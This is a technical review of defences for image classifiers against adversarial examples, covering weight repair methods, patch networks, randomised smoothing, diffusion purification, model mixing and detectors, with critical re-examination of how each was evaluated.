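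Some newer work adds the new operation during adversarial training instead of editing a finished network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents A3, a small module that rescales a network's activations to strengthen its internal features, and reports gains across several networks and adversarial training methods. Its design rules require the module to be differentiable so that it does not obscure the gradient. This excludes the jumps in JumpReLU and MeanSparse, but gradient masking is still possible, because scaling up a network's logits can also make the gradient vanish. A module that rescales activations therefore needs to be tested with an attack designed around its scaling, even if the module is differentiable.

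## Can individual faults be repaired, and does the repair generalise?

Repair methods can correct nearly every adversarial example on a given list, often with little loss of standard accuracy. They are much less effective on examples outside the list, and the strongest results reported for those examples come from tests that give the patched classifier help it would not have in real use.

The methods apply a routine from software engineering to a network's weights instead of code. Given a list of failures, they look for the weights responsible and try to change them without breaking the cases that already work.

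### Solving for new weights

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) follows this routine closely and restricts each repair to a single layer. It first identifies suspect units. For a misread 7, the suspect in the last layer is the unit that scores 7. Units in earlier layers have no known correct output, so the method finds patterns of on and off units that go with correctly classified 7s, takes the pattern shared by the most images, and marks as suspect the units that deviate from it on the misread 7s. It then picks the suspect units' incoming weights that carry stronger signals on failing images than on passing ones, adds an unknown δ to each, and uses a constraint solver to find values that make the network classify every listed image correctly.

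Their worked example has two classes. For one misread input, the last two hidden units output 0.33 and 3.2, which gives class 0 a score of 5.905. The correct class, 1, scores

2.5 × 0.33 + 1.5 × 3.2 = 5.625

Adding δ to the weight of 1.5 raises this score by 3.2δ, so δ must exceed 0.0875 to correct the label. δ must also be small enough that the inputs the network already classifies correctly keep their labels. For one of them, class 0 leads by 8 to 6 and the second unit outputs 4, so δ must stay below 0.5. The solver returns δ = 0.1.

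Solving for one repair that covers all classes is hard, so NNrepair produces a separate repair for each class and combines them by merging or voting. On handwritten digits, last-layer repair raised accuracy on attacked test images from 28.37% to 38.77% and lowered standard accuracy from 97.87% to 94.73%. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.05. In the main results for a CIFAR-10 network with 890,000 weights, repair raised accuracy on attacked images by only 0.34 points, from 35.96%, and left standard accuracy almost unchanged at 81%. The largest gain in the other settings was 1.80 points.

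Usman and colleagues generated the adversarial test images by attacking the original network, before the repair. A real attacker would rerun the attack on the repaired network, so even the 10.40 points are probably an overestimate. Usman and colleagues concede that the gains on larger models are not very significant and that the method offers no formal guarantee. They wanted to show that one technique could address several kinds of fault, including adversarial examples.

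### A handful of adversarial examples

Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, let every weight change but look for the smallest change overall. If ŵ stands for the original weights, the problem is:

minimise over w the squared distance ‖w − ŵ‖², subject to two conditions:

- for every listed adversarial example, the correct label's score exceeds every other score by at least δ
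- the loss on the training images is no higher than before

This method needs no fresh attacks, unlike adversarial fine-tuning. The conditions are curved surfaces in weight space, so Zhao and Kronqvist replace them with flat approximations, solve the easier problem, add new approximations at the solution, and repeat up to 20 times. They also try ten points on the line between the old weights and each solution, then choose the candidate that best balances the two conditions. That candidate may not fully satisfy either condition.

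The table shows some of their results. The PGD budget was 0.1 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Weights in network | Listed examples | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 162,710 | None | 98.6 | 4.0 |
| Digits | 162,710 | 10 | 98.5 | 45.9 |
| Digits | 162,710 | 50 | 98.5 | 65.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 174,970 | None | 82.8 | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 174,970 | 10 | 82.2 | 36.4 |
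| CIFAR-10 | 174,970 | 40 | 82.2 | 43.9 |

One adversarial example per digit raised accuracy under PGD by more than 40 points. But simply adding 50 examples to the ordinary training set raised the same network's accuracy by 1.5 points.

The CIFAR-10 results are doubtful. An ordinary network should have almost no accuracy left at 8/255, yet this one kept 30.5%, so the three-step attack must have been weak. After the repair with 40 examples, a one-step attack left 42.4% accuracy, slightly less than the three-step attack did. That can happen when a network masks its gradients, or when a tester reuses images made for the original network. The digits results don't show these problems, but they also rest on simple attacks. The repair is also slow, taking between 19 and 30 hours for the CIFAR-10 network on a laptop processor, although Zhao and Kronqvist expect that running the evaluations in parallel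 would cut this considerably.

Zhao and Kronqvist also prove that a finite list of examples can be enough to make a network fully robust around its training images, if the repair problem has a solution. A network's scores can change only so fast as the image changes, so correcting one example by a margin of δ also corrects a small region around it, and finitely many such regions cover everything an attacker can reach. However, even if each corrected example protected a region half as wide as the attacker's budget in every pixel, covering the l-infinity ball around a single CIFAR-10 image would take 2³⁰⁷² examples, or about 10⁹²⁵. Zhao and Kronqvist accept that the list may be impossibly long, but argue that improving robustness takes far fewer examples than guaranteeing it.

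### From points to neighbourhoods

A repaired adversarial example may have a new one very close to it. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows this with APRNN, an earlier method that finds new weights by linear programming. APRNN corrected all 50 listed adversarial examples for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and lowered standard accuracy by only 1.8 points, but AutoAttack then fooled the repaired network on the same 50 images. Longer lists lowered standard accuracy further without making the network any harder to attack. With 1,000 examples at 8/255, APRNN lowered a VGG19's standard accuracy by 82.1 points, to about the level of guessing, and AutoAttack still succeeded every time.

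APRNN can in principle prove that a repair holds throughout a region by checking the region's corners. But the box around a 784-pixel digit image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so this is infeasible for images.

Chi and colleagues' own method, PatchPro, avoids the corners and leaves the original network N untouched. It works as follows:

1. For each image xᵢ that needs repair, it stores the neighbourhood of all inputs within r of xᵢ in every pixel, and creates a small patch network Pᵢ, usually a single linear layer.

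2. An indicator checks which stored neighbourhoods contain an incoming image x. The system adds the outputs of the matching patches to the original scores: F(x) = N(x) + the sum of Pᵢ(x) over those patches.

3. A verification program called DeepPoly calculates, for each wrong label, an upper limit on how far its score could exceed the correct label's anywhere in the neighbourhood. The patch's training loss is the sum of the positive limits.

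4. If every limit is negative, no input in the neighbourhood can get the wrong label, and the repair is proven. If training stalls first, PatchPro cuts the neighbourhood in two along the pixel that matters most and bounds each half separately, which gives tighter limits.

Suppose the limits for three wrong labels are −0.4, 0.3 and −1.2. The loss is 0.3, so training continues. This can happen even if no adversarial example exists, because DeepPoly's limits are often higher than the true maximum.

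On handwritten digits, PatchPro provably repaired every listed neighbourhood, in tests with up to 1,000 neighbourhoods and budgets up to 0.3, without lowering standard accuracy. Repairing 1,000 neighbourhoods took 12 to 21 minutes, depending on the network and budget.

The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because the indicator has already matched the input to a similar stored image. A few lines of code that returned that image's label would give the same guarantee. Different photographs nearly always differ by more than 8/255 in at least one pixel, so a new photograph will almost never fall inside a stored neighbourhood.

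Verification also takes too much computation in deep networks, and its results are too imprecise because DeepPoly's bounds loosen with every layer. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, Chi and colleagues therefore attach the patches near the end of the network, where the patches read features instead of pixels. They estimate which feature values an attacker can produce from the results of attacks they run. These attacks can miss some values, so the repair is no longer proven, as they acknowledge. This makes the abstract's claim of provable repair in all cases on several high-dimensional datasets too strong.

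### Which patch should a new image get?

PatchPro's most surprising results are for test images outside every stored neighbourhood. It assigns such an image all the patches whose stored images have the same predicted label. For example, if the original network classifies a new photograph as a cat, PatchPro assigns it every cat patch.

With this rule, a VGG19 with 93.4% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept 93.4% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and a ResNet152 with 68.2% on Tiny ImageNet kept 68.2% at 4/255. AutoAttack did not fool either network on any image that the network had classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 result was the same whether PatchPro had repaired 50 images or 1,000. The best CIFAR-10 network in the MeanSparse comparison reached only about 74% before editing.

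The likely explanation is how the test assigns patches. Chi and colleagues choose them using the original network's prediction for the unaltered image, and keep the same patches for every altered version of it. A classifier in use receives only the altered version. If an attack makes the original network label a cat as a dog, the rule selects the dog patches, whose training favours the label "dog". The test avoids this by using the prediction made before the attack.

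Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When a single patch was applied to every image, it corrected only 8% to 18% of the listed examples, and the network's label stayed the same under attack on at most 8% of other test images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assignment rule, because one linear patch also has to handle examples with different correct labels.

Chi and colleagues list wrongly assigned patches as a limitation, and suggest that a separate detector could recognise an adversarial example and recover its correct label before the system chooses patches. But a detector that could reliably recover the correct label would already be a robust classifier, so the patches would add little. The detector would also need to be tested with an adaptive attack designed against it, like the ones Tramèr and colleagues used to break published detectors.

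### Switching between old and new filters

A patch that depends on the input has to choose its behaviour from the altered image alone. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepPatch*, build a switch that does this. (An unrelated repair method, presented at the DeepTest workshop the same year, has the same name.)

Wei and colleagues' method is for convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each detect one pattern across the image. They turn off each filter in turn and measure how accuracy on distorted images changes. They then add replacements, with new weights, for the filters whose removal raises that accuracy most or lowers it least. They train only the replacements, on a mixture of clean and distorted images, and keep the original filters alongside them.

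The switch sits in the first patched layer. It runs both the old and new filters there and calculates the share of positions at which exactly one of them is active. Clean images tend to give a low share and distorted images a high one, so the threshold is midway between the two averages on held-out images. If the share is above the threshold, the whole network uses the replacement filters, and if it is below, the network behaves exactly as it did before the patch.

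Wei and colleagues tested patching on Gaussian blur and spatial changes such as rotation, which are not attacks fitted to the network. Before patching, a ResNet32 with about 467,000 weights had 93.5% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, 42.3% on blurred images and 39.0% on spatially altered ones. A ResNet18 with 11.3 million weights had 72.7%, 30.6% and 61.5% on the same three measures for Tiny ImageNet. They report that the patched networks kept their standard accuracy and became substantially more accurate on distorted images, while the competing methods either lost a lot of standard accuracy or gained little robustness.

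The result is useful for cameras that lose focus or move. Returning exactly to the old behaviour is a weakness against an attacker, who can keep the share of mismatched positions below the threshold and so face the original network, with all its adversarial examples. An adaptive attack would add that condition to PGD's loss. Wei and colleagues designed the switch to protect standard accuracy, and it should be judged on how well it does so.

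### Short repair programs

In 2025 Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, gave up on correcting every listed input. They point out that provable repair usually becomes infeasible beyond a few hundred inputs, and search instead for a patch that gets as many right as possible. The patch is a program of up to ten instructions, placed between the network's encoder, which turns the image into 256 to 512 features, and its final layer. One of their programs for CIFAR-10 reads:

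v₃ = v₁₀₀ + 3.267; v₁₃₆ = v₂ / v₅₁; v₁₂₁ = −3.761

The method overwrites three features and leaves the rest unchanged. The idea is to replace features that an attack disturbs with combinations of features that the attack disturbs less.

The search tool, DefEnSyn, tries a million programs of each length, starting with programs of one instruction. It scores each program by how many of 750 images the network classifies correctly, with and without an attack. It increasingly favours features that appeared in good programs, and it keeps the 30 best programs that change different sets of features. The patched network runs one of the 30 at random for each image.

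The results below are for ImageNet. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after the patch, in per cent.

| Network | Attack | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 22 million weights | Square, l-infinity 4/255 | 79.7 → 79.5 | 7.7 → 77.4 |
| DeiT, 22 million weights | Square, l-infinity 4/255 | 79.2 → 78.8 | 5.0 → 76.4 |
| ViT, 6 million weights | Square, l2 0.5 | 69.3 → 69.3 | 54.2 → 69.2 |
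| ResNet18, 12 million weights | Sparse-RS, few pixels | 71.8 → 70.5 | 6.6 → 65.0 |

Finding the programs for ConvNeXt took an hour, while the adversarial training used for comparison took 49 hours and reached 52.0% under the same attack.

These are all black-box attacks that compare scores from one query to the next. Randomly switching between programs disrupts the comparison, much as SHIELD's random heads did for text. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's tests suggest that this switching accounts for most of the gain. With one fixed program instead of 30, accuracy under Square Attack did not rise. With completely random programs, standard accuracy fell to 27.1%, but the attack lowered it by less than one more percentage point. The search therefore seems to matter mainly because it finds programs that vary the scores without greatly reducing standard accuracy.

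Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen argue that black-box attacks are the more realistic threat for a model that people can only query online. That is reasonable, but a black-box attacker could still repeat each query and average the scores, or prepare the adversarial image on a public copy of the unpatched network. Until someone tests both methods, the table shows protection against standard query attacks but provides little evidence of how many adversarial examples remain.

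### Faults that stay put

Repair generalises better when the fault is the same every time, as with a backdoor, where one trigger causes every error. NNrepair raised accuracy on digits carrying a trigger from 10.4% to 55.9% without information about what the trigger looked like, and lowered standard accuracy by about three points. On a CIFAR-10 network with a small white square as its trigger, NNrepair reached only 15.9% to 19.7%. A single repair program from DefEnSyn reached 43.1% on the same network, with standard accuracy falling from 72.3% to 70.7%. Random switching among 30 programs reached only 34.2%, because switching disrupts attacks that search using the network's answers, and this trigger is fixed.

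Proofs are also more useful when a rule defines the faulty region in advance. Chi and colleagues tested PatchPro on 35 small networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks take five numbers as input. All 35 broke a safety rule that covers a fixed range of inputs. One patch per network corrected every violation in the tests, in about 21 seconds on average, and changed none of the decisions on a separate set of 5,000 inputs. The indicator can check each input against the rule directly, so it doesn't need the original values from before an attack.

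## Can a defence be added around an unchanged classifier?

Voting over noisy copies of each image is the only defence that leaves every weight unchanged and comes with a useful proof of robustness for any classifier. The proof covers small l2 changes, and each prediction requires running the classifier a hundred or more times. Filters built from image generators reach 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks, down from about 71% in earlier tests, when they seemed to beat adversarial training.

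### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top label wins a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change shorter than the following l2 radius can alter the result:

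radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a standard normal variable has a 99% chance of being below Φ⁻¹(0.99), which is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

The proof works because changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most votes stay the same. In the worst case, the boundary between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and the winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, the share starts at 99% and remains at least 91% after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1. The winning label can lose its majority only if the change is at least 1.16 long. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks far too large for other proofs.

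Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a stated radius is wrong. The number of copies limits the radius. At that confidence, 100 copies that all get the same label certify at most 1.5σ, and 100,000 certify about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, but an owner can do this on a test set and use fewer copies in service. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, though the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force abstentions with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius.

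The certified radii are small compared with the perturbations that the l-infinity threat model allows. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 1.74. On ImageNet, where an image usually has 150,528 pixel values, even a limit of 4/255 allows a length of about 6.1. A certificate of radius 0.5 therefore covers only a small part of the perturbations allowed on either dataset.

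### Removing the noise before classifying

Smoothing works with any classifier in principle, but it gives almost no protection to an ordinary one. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, so the noisy copies differ greatly from the training images. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network still worked under heavy noise, but classifiers of photographs mostly do not. The winning share p is then low, and the winning label is often wrong. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by training their networks on noisy images from the start, but the owner of a finished classifier wants to avoid such training.

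In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The system adds random noise, the denoiser removes most of it, and the unchanged classifier labels the result. The vote and the proof stay the same, because the proof treats the denoiser and classifier together as one classifier. This is why the method doesn't fail like the image filters that Athalye and colleagues broke. The denoiser only has to remove noise that the defender added, so it doesn't have to find or remove the attacker's change.

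Salman and colleagues first trained denoisers to reproduce the clean image, then got better results by also training them to preserve the label that the classifier gave it. This extra training needs the classifier's gradients, so someone who can only query the classifier has to train the denoiser on other classifiers instead. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 7% without a denoiser, 45% with one trained on other classifiers and 56% with one trained on the classifier itself. They also put denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to any weights, though a customer would have to pay for every noisy copy of an image sent to the service.

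Diffusion models provided a much better denoiser. A diffusion model learns to recover an image from a version with a known amount of noise, which is what smoothing requires. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier without retraining either. They match σ to a noise level the diffusion model was trained to remove, then use the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. Image generation normally uses hundreds of small steps, but classifiers did worse on images denoised that way, probably because each step adds a little fresh noise and destroys information about the original.

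The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with standard accuracy in brackets. Standard accuracy differs between the columns because larger radii usually need more noise.

| System | Radius 0.5 (%) | Radius 1.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 4 (12) | 0 (0) |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, denoiser trained on other classifiers | 31 (56) | 12 (34) |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, denoiser trained on this classifier | 33 (60) | 14 (38) |
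| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 49 (67) | 37 (57) |
| BEiT-large with a public diffusion model | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) |

The last row was 14 points better at radius 0.5 than any earlier certified result. Part of the improvement comes from the classifier, BEiT-large, which has 305 million weights and 88.6% standard accuracy without added noise. Comparing it with a ResNet-50 therefore exaggerates the effect of the denoiser. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) used an ordinary ResNet-50, whose robust accuracy rose from 5.2% to 57.0% at a budget of 0.5 with a text-to-image diffusion model as the denoiser. At larger radii, the diffusion approach does worse than specially trained networks. At radius 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of photographs, while the best specially trained network reached 23.4%.

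Denoised images still differ from clean ones, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to reduce this mismatch. In Carlini and colleagues' work, fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 by only 2.5 points, from 63.0% to 65.5%.

"For free" means without extra training, but certification still takes time. The CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies a second on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so certifying one small image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

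### A front-end trained on attacks

Norouzzadeh, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Robustification of Pre-Trained Classifiers*, dropped the vote to avoid these repeated queries. They put an image-to-image network in front of a fixed classifier and trained only that network, using adversarial examples made against the whole system. The network is trained both to reproduce the original image and to help the classifier give the right label. This is adversarial training in which all the trainable weights are outside the classifier.

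They report higher robust accuracy than denoised smoothing, with one pass through each network instead of many. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because its figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the figure for denoised smoothing is a lower bound. The front-end also helped other classifiers to some degree, including some with different architectures. A supplier could therefore distribute one front-end to many users, like a software patch, though each user would have to test it with their own classifier.

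### Purifying images with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification uses the same public generators but is not designed to provide a proof. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds a moderate amount of noise meant to mask the attacker's change to the image, removes the noise over many small steps, and classifies the result once. Its designers reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), the best other defences at the time reached about 65% with the same classifier.

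Attacking a diffusion purifier with its full gradient takes a lot of memory, because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. The designers used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps on the way back instead of storing them, but *NADD* (2026) notes that this can overstate robust accuracy. BPDA is not an easy substitute, because it usually treats the defence as the identity function when computing gradients. That is nearly right for blurring or JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. The attacker also has to average over many runs because the purifier adds random noise.

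*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) examined these tests and recommended a stronger procedure. *DiffAttack* and *ADBM* (2024) then computed the gradient through the full chain of steps. The figures below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DiffPure's designers reported slightly different accuracies for different set-ups, so each row includes the reported accuracy used as its starting point.

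| Re-evaluation | Originally reported (%) | Re-measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Robust Evaluation*, as quoted in *ADBM* | 71.29 | 51.13 |
| *DiffAttack* | 70.64 | 46.88 |
| *ADBM* | 71.29 | 45.83 |

The last measurement used 512 images, so it has a margin of error of about four points and does not differ meaningfully from the one above it. Adding more attack steps or averaging over more random runs did not lower the accuracy further. A robust accuracy of 46% is close to that of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, though this classifier had no adversarial training. If the figure holds, purification still makes an ordinary classifier much more robust.

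Purification may not hold up as a defence. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers they will draw. They showed little ability to remove this attacker's changes, so most of their protection seems to come from randomness. *Shared Vulnerabilities* finds that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly weakens or redirects the attacker's changes.

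Unpredictability also makes the tests unreliable. When *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier on 100 images using an approximate gradient, accuracy was 69%, higher than without the attack. A second attempt with the full gradient succeeded, but it took two days on two A100 processors, more computing than most owners would use to check a purifier.

Attacks outside the usual budgets do even more damage. DiffBreak, the 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, changes broad, smooth features of an image rather than fine detail, and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep the image looking natural. A denoiser is unlikely to remove such changes. In the tests in *TARO* (2026), DiffBreak reduced both DiffPure and one-step denoising to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This doesn't contradict the certificates for one-step denoising, which apply to a vote and to changes within a stated l2 radius. *TARO*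 reports that its own purifier stayed much more robust under DiffBreak, but a new purifier needs to be tested against attacks designed for it, because DiffPure also looked strong until other researchers tested it that way.

According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), nobody has published an adaptive attack that breaks DiffuseDef or MaskPure, the two main purifiers for text. DiffPure's history suggests that this reflects a lack of testing, not that the purifiers are robust.

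### Letting a robust classifier overrule an accurate one

An owner who can obtain a robust classifier for the same task doesn't have to give up the accurate one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, run both on each image and average their probabilities:

mixed = (1 − α) · accurate + α · robust

Suppose α is 0.6 and the accurate classifier puts all its weight on one label, as in MixedNUTS. The robust classifier can overrule it only if the robust classifier's top label leads the accurate classifier's label by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the robust classifier gives these labels probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, its top label wins by 0.54 to 0.43. If it gives them 0.50 and 0.30, the accurate classifier's label wins by 0.58 to 0.30.

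This works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. When the robust classifier is wrong on a clean image, its confidence is usually low, so the accurate classifier determines the mixture's prediction. Under attack, the accurate classifier may be completely wrong, but a confident robust classifier overrides it. The weight α has to be at least one half, because otherwise the accurate classifier would always determine the prediction and the mixture would have no robustness. MixedNUTS widens the difference in confidence by transforming the robust classifier's logits. It has three parameters to tune in total and requires no network training.

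On CIFAR-100, the mixture's standard accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model at the time, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. This is consistent with its small loss of standard accuracy in *VanillaBench*. Giving the accurate classifier's whole vote to one label flattens its gradient, which could have made gradient-based attacks fail even where the mixture was vulnerable. Bai and colleagues therefore tested it with attacks designed to get around this, as well as with AutoAttack. Unlike ZePAD, the mixture uses a fixed weight α, which limits how much a classifier can contribute when it is confident but fooled.

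The mixture runs two large networks on every image, and its robustness comes from an adversarially trained model. But an owner who can download such a model can use the mixture to recover, with little extra work, much of the accuracy that adversarial training takes away.

### Refusing suspicious inputs

A detector can withhold some of a classifier's answers without changing the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a detector that accepts an image only if it can prove that every input within ε of that image has the same label. A successful adversarial example has an original image with a different label within ε of it, so an image that meets this condition cannot be a successful attack.

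The proof uses the margin q, the gap between the top two scores, and the network's Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which its scores can change. Under an l2 limit, the detector refuses every image with

q < √2 · L · ε

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the detector refuses any image with a margin below about 0.71. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that refused everything would also satisfy it. On SortNet, a network built to have L = 1, the detector caught every attack but refused 31.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.3 and 58.5% at ε = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compare the 31.5% with 59.0% for a detector that uses SortNet's own certified radii. The two tests are identical under their formula for the radius, so the difference must come from how the radii were calculated.

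An ordinary pretrained network has no useful known value of L. Zhang and colleagues estimate one by attacking the incoming image z themselves, for ten steps within ε, to get a second image z′. They then use the difference in margins as the slope:

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

Here q(z′) is the margin of z's label at z′, which is negative if the label changes. The detector refuses z when q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting for L′, the right-hand side becomes q(z) − q(z′), so the condition simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore refuses an image whenever its own ten-step attack changes the label. A second version, which also uses a nearby point with a large margin, refuses all of these images and possibly a few more.

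The false alarms occur because an ordinary classifier has adversarial examples around most clean images too, so the detector has to refuse those images. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG16, the detector caught every attack in the main tests but refused 15% of clean images at an l2 budget of 0.05, 30% at 0.1 and 93% at the usual budget of 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained the VGG16, the false-alarm rate of the detector's second version at 0.5 fell from 94% to 32%. The detector is therefore practical at that budget only if the classifier is already fairly robust.

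The results on ImageNet look better. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the defence refuses 34% of clean photographs at a budget of 0.5. But the text-to-image study found that an ordinary ResNet-50 had only 5.2% robust accuracy at that budget. If both studies scale pixel values the same way, a thorough search should change the label of most photographs, so the ten-step search must miss many adversarial examples. An attacker could look for an altered image from which the search fails to find a way back to the correct label. Zhang and colleagues tried an attack that maximises the wrong label's margin, and it evaded the detectors on at most 2.8% of photographs. But even without a detector, that attack changed the label of fewer than half the photographs at 0.5, so it was probably far from the strongest available.

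They also report that 62% to 83% of successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network were "formally certified" as well as detected. Checking the certification condition requires the original image, which a defender never sees. The percentage also covers only attacks that the researchers had already found, so an owner cannot use it to estimate how many future attacks will get through. They do distinguish this level of protection from the full guarantee for networks with a known L.

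The detector is at least fast, taking 0.19 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 3.8 seconds for a detector that uses randomised smoothing with several hundred noisy copies.

### Reusing a diffusion model's features

In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) replace the classifier but avoid most of the training. They add noise to an image, pass it once through part of a frozen diffusion model, and train a small classification head on the internal features. No part of the process uses adversarial examples. They hope that small changes to an image will barely affect the features of a network trained to remove noise.

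One head on CIFAR-10 had 73% standard accuracy and 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 44% under Auto-PGD and 37% under a basic iterative attack. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should not be higher. The random noise in the system may have interfered with AutoAttack, or the tests may have used different images. The 56% would be remarkable for so little training if it were reliable. Another head, with 77% standard accuracy, had just 5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

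The ImageNet results are doubtful too, because they rely on a ten-step PGD attack that hardly lowered the accuracy of any diffusion-based head on CIFAR-10. Under that attack, one head's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 46.3%. Yagoda and colleagues accept that their heads are less accurate and less robust than the best adversarially trained networks. The frozen features probably give some robustness at high noise levels, but how much is unclear.

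### Adapting the model to each input

An attacker prepares an adversarial example for a fixed model, so another idea is to change the model after the image arrives. Yan and Ng (2021), in *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, do this for every image separately:

1. The model predicts a label.
2. The defender attacks the image again to see which label comes next. One of the two labels was correct for 87% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.
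3. The defender fine-tunes the model for 50 rounds on training images from those two classes, shifted by the change found in step 2.
4. The fine-tuned model classifies the image, and the system returns to the original weights for the next one.

The method raised accuracy under PGD from 46.8% to 64.5%. The starting model was already adversarially trained, so the method improved a robust model rather than creating one. It also increased the time per image about 4,500-fold, from 0.0017 to 7.75 seconds.

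Yan and Ng made the adversarial examples against the original model and submitted the same images after fine-tuning, so the 64.5% doesn't measure accuracy against an attacker who adapts to the whole defence. Their comparison suggests that this matters, because fine-tuning on random training images, with no information about the two likely labels, raised accuracy to 57.9%. Well over half the gain therefore came from moving the weights away from the ones under attack.

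They argue that the changing weights would hinder an attacker. However, when they computed the gradient twice for the same image, with separate fine-tuning each time, the sign was the same for 91% of pixel values. An attacker who ran the defence on a private copy would get a fairly reliable gradient, though each step would take several seconds.

Nobody seems to have published that attack, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine similar defences that adjust the image or the model during use. All nine were less robust than originally reported. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy in per cent and time relative to the underlying model.

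| What the defence does to each input | Reported | Re-measured | Underlying model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it in steps | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| Adjusts the image until altered copies get similar outputs | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Adjusts the image to restore natural structure | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Adjusts the image to lower an attack detector's score | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
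| Adjusts the image to raise confidence in the predicted label | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust model slightly weaker. The last defence in the table could not have helped even in theory, because it makes the classifier more confident in its prediction without changing the prediction. The only large gain for an ordinary model came from adding and removing noise, which is closely related to diffusion purification.

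Some of the inflated figures came from a default setting in AutoAttack, which returns an image unaltered when the attack fails. Several designers had run AutoAttack on the underlying model and tested their defence on the resulting images, most of which were therefore clean. Kang and colleagues' differential-equation block scored 60.9% accuracy on images copied this way, but 52.2% on images chosen for the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the underlying model. Anyone who tests a patch with copied adversarial examples should check how many of them are unaltered.

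### What each defence costs in use

| Defence | Work per prediction | Guarantee | Needs a robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a denoiser | 100 or more runs of denoiser and classifier | An l2 radius, with high probability | No |
| Front-end trained on attacks | One run of each network | None | No, but the front-end needs adversarial training |
| Diffusion purification | Many denoising steps and one classification | None | No |
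| MixedNUTS | One run of two classifiers | None | Yes |
| Detection for pretrained classifiers | About ten gradient steps | None unless L is known | Not strictly, but false alarms are high without one |
| Head on diffusion features | One partial run of a diffusion model | None | No |
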